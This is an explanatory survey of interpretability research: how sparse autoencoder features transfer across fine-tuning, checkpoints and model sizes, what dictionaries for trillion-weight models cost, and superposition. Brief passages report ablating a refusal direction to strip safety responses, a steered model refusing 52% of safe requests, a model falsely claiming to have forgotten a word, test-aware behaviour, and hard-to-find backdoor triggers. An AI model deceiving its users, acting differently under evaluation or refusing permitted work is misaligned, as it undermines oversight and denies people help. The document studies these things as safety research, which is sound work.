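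A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can still fit a model after fine-tuning, even though the model uses the dictionary's entries differently. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples each. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. But when Chopra passed these activations through a fixed sparse autoencoder, the resulting latents were less similar. At layer 22, their similarity was 0.557 for a logical inference task and 0.707 for training in refusing harmful requests, while at layer 7 it stayed near 0.9.

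These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. A latent switches on only when its input exceeds a threshold, so a change of that size can turn many latents on or off.

Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most, about 13–17% of all tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both, but the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the chat model's activations reasonably well. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. A researcher can therefore reuse the old list of features but has to check again what activates each one.

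### Sorting features with a crosscoder

An SAE from the base model can describe a chat model only in terms of the base model's directions. If fine-tuning has created a new feature, it will end up in the reconstruction error, or the SAE will represent it with a misleading mix of old latents. A crosscoder is designed to avoid this by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 combine several layers of one model, but the same design can combine two models:

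1. Both models process the same text, and researchers record the activations of each at a chosen layer for every token.
2. An encoder takes the two activation vectors together and computes a single list of latent activations, nearly all of them zero.
3. Each latent has two directions, one for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs model A's activations from the A directions and model B's from the B directions, using the same latent activations for both.
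4. Training reduces the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty. In the original version, a latent's penalty is its activation multiplied by (p + q) and by a constant λ, where p and q are the lengths of its A and B directions.
5. After training, researchers calculate r = q / (p + q) for each latent. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, a value near 1 that only B does, and a value near 0 that only A does.

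If A is a base model and B is its chat version, the latents with r near 1 should be the features that fine-tuning added. Galichin and colleagues cite crosscoder work that found such latents for tool use and apologising.

However, the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length w to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length c. The squared error is (w − c)² and the penalty is λc. Their sum is smallest when c = w − λ/2, or when c = 0 if w is less than λ/2. If λ is 0.5 and the concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the crosscoder will give it length 0.75 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so r is 1. The concept then looks like a product of fine-tuning, even though the base model already had it.

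The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. It is the same for one latent with directions of length p and q as for two latents that always activate together, one with only the A direction and one with only the B direction. Training may therefore produce a "base-only" latent and a "chat-only" latent for a concept that both models have.

Researchers who compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B found that a standard crosscoder labeled many latents as chat-only when the base model had them too. They developed a test that measures how strongly each supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations, including the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. They also replaced the sparsity penalty, which rewards short directions, with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text. This substantially reduced the number of false differences.

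A crosscoder can also make the opposite error. It has a limited number of latents, and a latent that reduces reconstruction error for both models is usually more useful than one that does so for only one model. Rare features of the new model may therefore get no latent. The method also needs activations from both the new model and the older one.

### Later checkpoints of the same model

Developers sometimes continue the main stage of training, as DeepSeek did when it made V3.1 from the base of V3. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) examined what long training does to individual neurons, using 35 copies of OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for programming, saved between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the word "for" at the start of a loop, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and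 tracked which neurons were in this set.

The model learned the relevant grammar early. For 16 of these elements, Wilam could measure how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar determines, such as the colon after a loop's first line. For most of the 16, the predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training. But for all 169 elements, the set of neurons kept changing until the end of training. Only 14% of the neurons identified after 84 billion tokens were still in the set at 2 trillion. Removing the latest set from the final model raised its loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did. Removing the earlier set raised it by only 0.14 more, which could be chance.

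A map of these neurons made after 4% of training would therefore have been mostly useless by the end, even though the model's grammar had hardly changed. However, 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned, while 17% of similar neurons that had not been in it later joined. Wilam concludes that each element has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that the model uses a changing selection of them.

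The changes slowed as training went on, and slowed further when the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. They changed the training data at the same time, so the cause is uncertain. Even late in training, another 84 to 126 billion tokens changed about 30% of a set, beyond what measurement noise would produce. This is one training run of one small model, but it suggests that a neuron's function can change even when the model's behaviour is stable.

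Brains have this problem too. Neuroscientists have found that which neurons carry a representation can change over days or weeks while an animal behaves as before. They call this "representational drift", a term Wilam borrows. Findings about the worm's named neurons carry over better than findings about many neurons in a mammal's cortex.

Circuits seem to be more stable than lists of neurons. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits for several simple language tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models. The attention heads performing a step sometimes changed, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Wilam describes a 2026 study by Yao and colleagues that found a similar pattern in subject-verb agreement. In all ten training runs of Pythia-410M, accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the heads responsible kept changing. The number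 of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then remained involved. A small core of important neurons may therefore be more stable than the 7,373 neurons in each of Wilam's sets.

### The same design trained again

If a developer trains the same design twice on the same data but starts from different random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 447 to do the same thing in both models. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Researchers who have studied a neuron in the first model therefore have to search the second for one that behaves like it.

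Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five training runs of GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. Such a large search would find some correlation by chance, so they repeated it after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer and subtracted the new average from the original. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

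Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, a little over 1%, passed the cut-off of 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but these results are still far from the worm, in which every neuron recurs from one animal to the next.

The neurons that do recur across models are unusually useful to researchers because most have a clear interpretation. Some respond to words starting with a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. Others have a recognisable effect on the output, such as raising or lowering the model's certainty about the next token, or switching off an attention head. Recurring neurons tend to activate rarely but strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that represents one thing.

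In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons, those that recur across training runs, in five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Removing these neurons significantly affected the models' predictions. By Wilam's account of the study, more than 80% of them persisted from step 100,000 to step 300,000. That fits with Wilam's own results if universal neurons are also the ones that persist during training.

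A figure of 1–5% probably understates how much two training runs have in common, because it includes only one-to-one matches between neurons. Networks often spread a feature across many neurons, so two networks can share a feature without having any matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly on image networks, in which retrained networks learned the same small subspaces of activations but divided them among neurons differently. SAEs can be used to look for such features, but many of the features found by one SAE are missing from another trained on the same model.

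Attention heads are easier to compare across models. A head's scores show how much each token draws on the others, and those scores mean the same thing in any model that processes the same tokens. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses them to compare heads across training runs. It warns that a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease should not be treated as a definitive account of the disease unless it reappears when the model is trained again.

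At a coarser scale, retrained models look more alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the attention heads of a small model respond to different kinds of token. The overall shape of this map was very similar across four training runs, though the details differed, and the researchers examined only one run closely.

### Larger models and other families

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* compared Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models acquired each ability after a similar number of training tokens, and the same procedures and types of component often appeared at different sizes. Larger models tended to have more components in their circuits, so an account of a small model helped explain a larger one but left parts of it unexplained. Kimi K3 has a thousand times as many weights as the largest model in this comparison.

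Features can also carry over between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) converted a small model's residual stream vectors into a larger model's by multiplying them by a fitted matrix and adding a constant. They used the same conversion to transfer an SAE to the larger model. Starting from the transferred SAE reduced the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to 50%. This shows that the two models represent much of the text in similar ways, though the transferred SAE still needed further training. Some kinds of feature transferred better than others.

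The best evidence that findings carry over between separately designed models is that some types of component recur. Gurnee and colleagues note that curve detectors appear in many image networks, and that some features of these networks resemble features in brains. In language models, induction heads are common. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. Researchers have also found successor heads, which map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "two" to "three", in more than one model family.

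A mechanism found in one model may not recur in another, even when the task is simple. A tiny transformer learned modular addition with Fourier transforms, but Gurnee and colleagues cite later work on networks of this kind that found mixed evidence for a universal solution and more than one algorithm for the same task.

### Findings, motifs and methods

Researchers who ask whether results transfer between models may be asking whether a particular finding holds (this neuron detects commas), whether a motif recurs (models contain induction heads), or whether a method works again. The evidence differs a great deal across these three questions.

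Findings about particular parts of a model, such as what a given neuron does, are the least likely to carry over to the next. Results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggest that many of these findings survive pruning and ordinary fine-tuning, but the tests mostly measured how well whole SAE dictionaries fit, and few checked individual explanations. Long further training can make a list of neurons obsolete, and none of the recorded locations apply to a model trained from a new random initialization.

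Motifs recur across training runs and model sizes often enough that a researcher can know what to look for in a new model. Olah and colleagues once suggested that there might be a periodic table of circuits, which researchers could consult for any network. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the value of detailed manual work depends on how much circuits recur. If they were completely different in every model, it would be better to invest in automatic methods. Present evidence supports a partial table for small models and simple tasks, but nobody has shown that it would cover much of what a frontier model does.

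Methods have carried over best from one model to the next. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models, following a procedure that Google had used on Gemma and others had used on Llama. They then looked for a latent connected with refusing requests, and found latent 10661 at layer 18 in Qwen3-1.7B and latent 6848 at layer 19 in Qwen3-4B. Strengthening it raised the share of unsafe requests refused in one test set from 60% to 76% in the smaller model and from 69% to 95% in the larger. The larger model also refused 52% of safe requests, up from 3%. The method worked in both models, but the researchers had to repeat the search in each, and the side effects differed.

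### Why the model-specific part matters for safety

Even if 95% of a new model resembled the old one, ignoring the rest would be a mistake when safety is at stake, because developers use the later stages of training to change how a model responds to harmful requests. The differences between versions are concentrated in such behaviour.

Galichin and colleagues tested how well findings about a base model carry over to its chat version, using refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether it refuses. They searched the base model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) for latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. They then combined the top 64 latents from each search to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the combination based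 on the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to 10%, while removing the one based on the base model cut it only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five latents, so someone who had studied only the base model's activations could have used the same SAE for the chat model but would have picked mostly the wrong latents.

The usual measures, explained variance and added loss, can miss such differences because they are averages over a large amount of text, and a feature that is active on one token in a million barely affects them. But a safety researcher may need to find such a rare feature, for instance one that makes a model behave differently when it recognises a test. In the tests on Dream-7B, the base SAE did worst in the deepest layer and while the model was following instructions, which suggests that old tools are most likely to fail under those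 conditions.

Some evidence suggests that features found in one model can persist in the next. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on harmful content. The features responsible represented a kind of malicious character. They already existed in the base models, and fine-tuning strengthened them. Researchers could keep a list of such features and check for them in each new version, which would be much quicker than starting again. But the list would not include a dangerous feature that first appeared in the new version, and the refusal experiment shows that researchers would also have to remeasure when each known feature is active.

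## Model size and the cost of the tools

A common argument against interpretability is that models grow faster than the tools for studying them. Whether this is true depends on whether one measures the size of the largest model a tool has run on or the share of a model's layers, features and behaviour that it explains. Since 2023, researchers have run sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on far larger models than before, but SAEs still explain only a very small share of the largest ones.

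Biologists mostly avoid this problem because their animals stay the same size. The worm has the same number of neurons as when White and colleagues mapped them, so better microscopes bring biologists closer to finishing their work on it. They can choose a bigger animal when they are ready, such as the fruit fly. They finished mapping its adult brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024.

### From 512 neurons to a trillion weights

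Researchers train SAEs because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's team first reported success with the method in 2023, on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether SAEs would work on large models.

A year later, two companies had applied SAEs to their own commercial models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained one of 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. The interpretability company Goodfire then turned to the largest open models. In 2025, its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two SAEs for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights. In early 2026, its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described one for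 Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights that Moonshot had released only in November 2025.

The models were growing too. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the 1.04 trillion weights of Kimi K2 with the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3, released half a year earlier. By July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, DeepSeek had a model with 1.6 trillion weights and Moonshot had Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion. The leading open models grew about fourfold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, while the size of the models with published SAEs grew by about half from R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking. Models have therefore recently grown faster than SAEs have been scaled up, but the difference is a factor of less than three, which is small compared with the progress in scaling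 SAEs between 2023 and 2025.

Outsiders can't make the same comparison for closed models, because the companies that build them rarely publish their sizes. Templeton and colleagues did not give the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their graphs. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, compares scores with model size for only nine open-weight models, whose sizes are public.

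The *JFinBench* results also show that models can improve without growing. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 3.5 points higher with the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscores three models with about twice as many weights. Larger models still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and score across the nine models. But a tool that works on this year's largest model may also work on a better model of the same size next year.

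### Pricing an SAE for Kimi K2

Building a usable dictionary requires collecting activations, training the SAE and labelling its latents. Kimi K2 is a good model for estimating the cost because Moonshot published its dimensions and Goodfire described how it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same design. Kimi K2 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so each token's residual stream vector contains 7,168 numbers.

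To collect activations, researchers run text through the model and save each token's vector at a chosen layer. Goodfire did this for 3 billion tokens at one layer, and the saved vectors took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year, so Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running models at high speed. Programs like this are fast because they process many documents together, cut long ones into chunks and divide the work of each layer among several graphics processors (GPUs). These methods make it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token.

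Goodfire's version copies the vectors at a point where the GPUs have just combined their results, so each copy is complete. It moves the copies to disk in the background while the model carries on, and keeps a record of the document and position each came from. It also has the model read finished text, including replies generated beforehand, because models read much faster than they write. A machine with eight GPUs processes 14,000 tokens a second this way, so ten machines need about six hours:

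3,000,000,000 ÷ (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

That is 476 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

The next step is to train the dictionary. Given an activation vector x, the SAE calculates how active each latent i is, written fᵢ(x), and adds up the latents' directions dᵢ in those proportions, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

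‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first part of an SAE's training loss is the reconstruction error. The rest penalises active latents, so that the SAE describes each token with only a few of them. In the Sonnet SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the k most active latents and sets the others to zero.

Each latent needs one vector of length 7,168 to detect it and another to write it back. The number of parameters is therefore about 2 × width × latents. For a million latents:

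2 × 7,168 × 1,000,000 ≈ 14.3 billion

An SAE of this size at each of the 61 layers would bring the total to 875 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model's 1.04 trillion weights. But training the SAEs would take only about 0.5% as much computation as training the model, because they need far less text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. On 3 billion tokens, the 61 SAEs would need 1.6 × 10²² operations. Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion of its weights for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

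The last step is to label the latents, usually by showing a language model some passages that activate a latent and asking it what they have in common. If each latent takes 2,000 tokens of input and 50 of output, a million labels would cost $6,750 at Kimi K3's launch prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The table adds up the three steps, assuming GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations a second.

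| Step | One layer | All 61 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting activations | $1,400 | $1,400 or more |
| Training the SAEs | $540 | $33,000 |
| Labelling the latents | $6,750 | $412,000 |

One pass through the text can collect activations from every layer, so collection need not cost 61 times as much, but the activations would fill about 2,000 terabytes. These estimates are rough and leave out storage, salaries and failed runs. On the same assumptions, computing for Kimi K2's main training run would cost about $6 million. A well-funded laboratory could therefore afford a million latents at every layer, and would spend most of the money on labels.

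### Where the layers have been covered

Researchers have so far covered every layer only in much smaller models. The most thorough public example is Gemma Scope 2, which covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. For every layer, McDougall and colleagues list SAEs at three places (the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream), in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. That makes 12 SAEs per layer, or 744 for the 62 layers of the largest model. They also made transcoders, which predict a feed-forward part's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

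The project made so many tools partly because nobody knows which size or sparsity is best, and McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still disagree on how to measure the quality of an SAE. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, over 3,000 times as much as Goodfire's run, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The five Gemma models together have about 44 billion, so the tools have more than twenty times as many parameters as the models they describe. The original Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, the larger of its two models.

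*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, similarly provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion weights. Its dictionaries are quite small, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer. The table compares these projects with the work on larger models.

| Model | Weights | Year of the SAEs | Layers with an SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | not published | 2024 | 1 |
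| Claude 3 Sonnet | not published | 2024 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 2025 | at most 2 of 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2025 | all 62 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | 2026 | 1 of 61 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 2026 | all 40 |

The largest model in this table is about 30 times the size of the largest one whose layers are all covered. Companies may have better unpublished tools, but outsiders who want to follow a computation from the first layer to the last still have to use a fairly small model.

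Even a separate SAE for every layer may not be enough. Templeton and colleagues believe that large models spread many features over several layers, in which case an SAE for one layer captures only part of each. A cross-layer transcoder addresses this with latents that read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of tool to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent needs a separate direction for each layer it writes to, and a model with L layers has L(L + 1) / 2 pairs of reading and writing layers. Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, has 351 pairs, and Kimi K2 has 1,891. With only 100,000 latents per layer, the writing directions for Kimi K2 would contain 1.36 trillion numbers, more than the model has weights.

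McDougall and colleagues found a way to skip most unnecessary arithmetic, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of the square of that number. The number of parameters still grows with the square, and they had to spread the parameters over many processors. They made cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma models. For the others, they offer a tool that combines four layers.

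### What a larger model adds to the bill

The compute needed to train SAEs for a model depends on its width and number of layers, which have grown more slowly than the total number of weights. The table compares Kimi K2 with its successor, using the dimensions in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the newer model.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
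| Weights used per token | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts to choose from per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Neurons in those experts | 47 million | 253 million |
| Parameters in SAEs with a million latents per layer | 875 billion | 1.33 trillion |

Moonshot's K3 has more layers and experts than K2 but the same width, so an SAE latent for one layer needs no more parameters than it did for K2. A full set of million-latent SAEs, one for each layer, has grown by half, while the model has almost tripled in size. The SAEs have therefore become smaller relative to the model. Collecting the activations takes more compute, though, because K3 uses about three times as many weights for each token.

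However, a million latents may describe a smaller share of K3 than of K2. K3 has more than five times as many neurons in its experts, and some of them presumably store information that K2 lacked. Goodfire notes that larger models encode more concepts and finer distinctions, so their SAEs need more data. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking needed billions.

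New models also bring design changes that can make a tool harder to apply. The SAEs priced above describe the residual stream, but Kimi K3 replaces the stream's single running total with a method called attention residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the 93 layers form eight blocks, and the model keeps a summary of each finished block. Before almost every attention or feed-forward step, the model computes a weighted mixture of these summaries, the current block's total so far and the token's original vector. In the deepest layers, the mixture combines up to nine vectors. Researchers can still train an SAE on the mixture that a layer receives, but they have to decide which of these vectors to record, and they can no longer assume that a feature written at one layer stays in a shared total for later layers to read.

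### How much 34 million latents left out

Coverage of a model's features is harder to measure than coverage of its layers, because nobody has a full list of the features to compare with. Templeton and colleagues said they did not know how many features Claude 3 Sonnet had, or how they would recognise a complete set. They could still check whether they had found features for concepts the model plainly knew. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming it, took the five latents most active on the last token and had Sonnet describe what each responded to. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept.

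Sonnet could name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 65% of the SAE's latents were "dead", meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

Training methods have since reduced this waste. Following Gao and colleagues, *Qwen-Scope* adds a training term that encourages unused latents to become active, and reports that almost none of its SAEs have a significant number of dead latents. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because its dictionaries are much smaller. In Anthropic's smallest Sonnet SAE, which had a million latents, only about 2% were dead.

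Whether a concept got its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. An SAE with N live latents had a 50% chance of having a latent for a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens. For the largest SAE, this was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

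An SAE can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. One latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but a researcher searching the labels for "New York City" would not find it. The 60% figure therefore covers only the concepts someone can look up, which are fewer than the SAE represents.

Another test is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts text. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The SAE captured enough for a capable model, but lost much of what distinguished GPT-4 from a model trained with less computation. The Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the middle layer's activations, a figure that is even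 harder to translate into a share of the model's abilities.

### What it would cost to find everything

Templeton and colleagues also studied how SAEs improve with more computation. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. For each amount of computation, the researchers found the combination of latents and steps that gave the lowest loss, the sum of reconstruction error and penalty defined above. This loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of latents and steps also rose as power laws, with latents rising somewhat faster.

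Laboratories can use these laws to plan a large run from small ones, and Anthropic used them to choose how long to train its largest SAE. The laws don't predict how much of the model that SAE will cover. The link between a concept's frequency and the size of the dictionary is more useful for that, because an SAE also needs several examples of a rare concept to learn it. If the number of examples needed per concept is fixed, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, a dictionary with 1,000 times as many latents also needs 1,000 times as much text, so training it takes a million times as much computation.

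For Kimi K2, training the million-latent SAE at one layer took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A billion-latent SAE at the same layer would take 2.6 × 10²⁶, about 85 times as many as Moonshot used to train the entire model. Training one for each of the 61 layers would take about 5,000 times as many operations as training the model. These estimates assume that 3 billion tokens are about right for a million latents, but even if they are off by a factor of ten, the total would still far exceed the compute used to train the model.

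Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Anthropic wrote in its summary for a general audience that finding a full set with existing methods would be too expensive and would take vastly more computation than training the model had.

Researchers have since reduced the computation SAEs need. They can skip the arithmetic for inactive latents, or start from an SAE for a related model, which saved Chen and colleagues up to half the computation. Templeton and colleagues suggested dividing a dictionary into experts, as large language models do with their feed-forward layers. Another approach is to train the model itself with most of its weights at zero to make it easier to take apart, but such models need much more computation to reach the same ability.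 Cutting computation by a factor of two or even ten is useful for ordinary SAEs but hardly changes the prospect of finding every feature.

### Curved features can use up the dictionary

Adding latents may reveal fewer new features than the frequency rule implies. An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but a model might represent some properties, such as the time of year, as a curve or surface in activation space. The SAE can only approximate such a shape, using many latents that each cover a small part of it, and every extra latent slightly improves the approximation.

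An SAE is trained to reduce its average error, so a common curved feature can take up latents that would otherwise have gone to rare features. Suppose a curved feature appears on one token in 100, and n latents leave an error of 1/n. Adding another latent reduces the average error by about 0.01/n². For a simple feature that appears on one token in 100 million, a single latent removes an error of 1, which reduces the average error by 0.00000001. The two gains are equal when n is 1,000, so an ideally trained SAE would use 1,000 latents for the curved feature before using one for the rare feature.

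The result depends on how quickly the error falls. The error would be roughly 1/n if latents covered a two-dimensional surface evenly. On a four-dimensional surface, the error would fall only as 1/√n, and the same calculation gives about 6,300 latents. If a model has many common features like this, a larger SAE can keep reducing its loss, as the scaling laws predict, while finding few features that the smaller one lacked.

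Nobody has established how much of this happens in a frontier model. Templeton and colleagues considered curved features quite plausible. They found that one latent for San Francisco in the million-latent SAE corresponded to two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. These could be pieces of one surface or represent distinct aspects of the city. The larger SAEs also had nearby latents about earthquakes that the smallest one lacked, so at least some of the extra latents represented new concepts.

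### Does a safety researcher need full coverage?

Many practical questions concern a single behaviour, and one layer or a few features may be enough to answer them. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were during the reply and found a strongly active one for Chinese text, number 6159. They suppressed it without needing to know what the other features did, and the model then answered entirely in English.

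Researchers can also answer narrow questions about very large models. Goodfire found a latent for division in R1 and strengthened it while the model was working out 1,024 times 2, which made the model divide instead. Strengthening a latent for answering quickly made R1 spend less time thinking about the meaning of life. Goodfire also used its SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking to change that model's reasoning while the model was writing it.

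A researcher who knows what to look for may be able to use a linear probe instead of an SAE. A probe is a single direction fitted to examples with and without some property. For one layer of Kimi K2, it has about 7,000 parameters, while a million-latent SAE has 14.3 billion. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a full set of good SAEs is expensive compared with probes. But a probe needs new examples for every concept, whereas an SAE provides many concepts at once, and finding the relevant latents usually takes only one or a few prompts.

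Templeton and colleagues compared probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents on several concepts, using the same handful of examples for both. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them most, and most of these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the SAE latents succeeded. They cautioned that this applied only to probes made from very few examples. With more examples, a probe may well be the better choice for a known risk.

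Changing a few features can also go wrong in ways that vary between models. Goodfire's changes to R1 had no effect if they began with the first word of the reasoning, which is where they would begin on most models. They worked only after R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". When Goodfire made some changes stronger, R1 went back to its original behaviour before eventually becoming incoherent. A feature that controls a behaviour in one test may therefore not control it in another.

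With partial coverage, it is much harder to show that something is absent from a model than to show that it is present. If a latent for deception is active and suppressing it makes the model more honest, it doesn't matter that the SAE lacks millions of other latents. But an SAE that lacks latents for 40% of the London boroughs cannot be used to show that a model has no hidden goal, and an SAE for one layer can also miss a computation that happens in later layers.

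Even a small SAE can reveal things that nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context. The model's reply falsely stated that it had forgotten the word. Unexpectedly, they found that a latent for internal conflict was active just before this reply. When they strengthened the latent, the reply included the word and stated that the model could not really forget it. The latent came from the smallest of their three SAEs, which were trained on a single layer.

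The frequency rule may explain why this worked. People often write about conflict, lying and secrecy, so even a modest SAE is likely to have latents for these general ideas. It is much less likely to have one for something rare in its training text, such as the phrase that triggers a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to that phrase).

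## Superposition: many concepts stored in the same neurons

A network with n neurons can store more than n features if only a few of them are active at a time. This is called superposition, and it is the leading explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A network stores a feature by adding a vector in that feature's direction to the activations. To read the feature back, a later part of the network takes the dot product of the activations with the same direction. If all the directions are at right angles, the other features don't affect the reading, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. More directions fit if they overlap slightly, but then an active feature also changes the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own. This effect is called interference.

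### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. Each network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, b adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I:

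L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment there were five features, but the hidden vector h had only two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

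Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so their directions have a cosine of 0.31. Corners that are not neighbours are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose one feature is 1 and the other four are 0. If the directions have length 1, the values before b and ReLU are applied are 0.31 for the active feature's two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative b can remove the 0.31. If the directions have length 1.20 and b is −0.45, the active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so the reconstruction is perfect.

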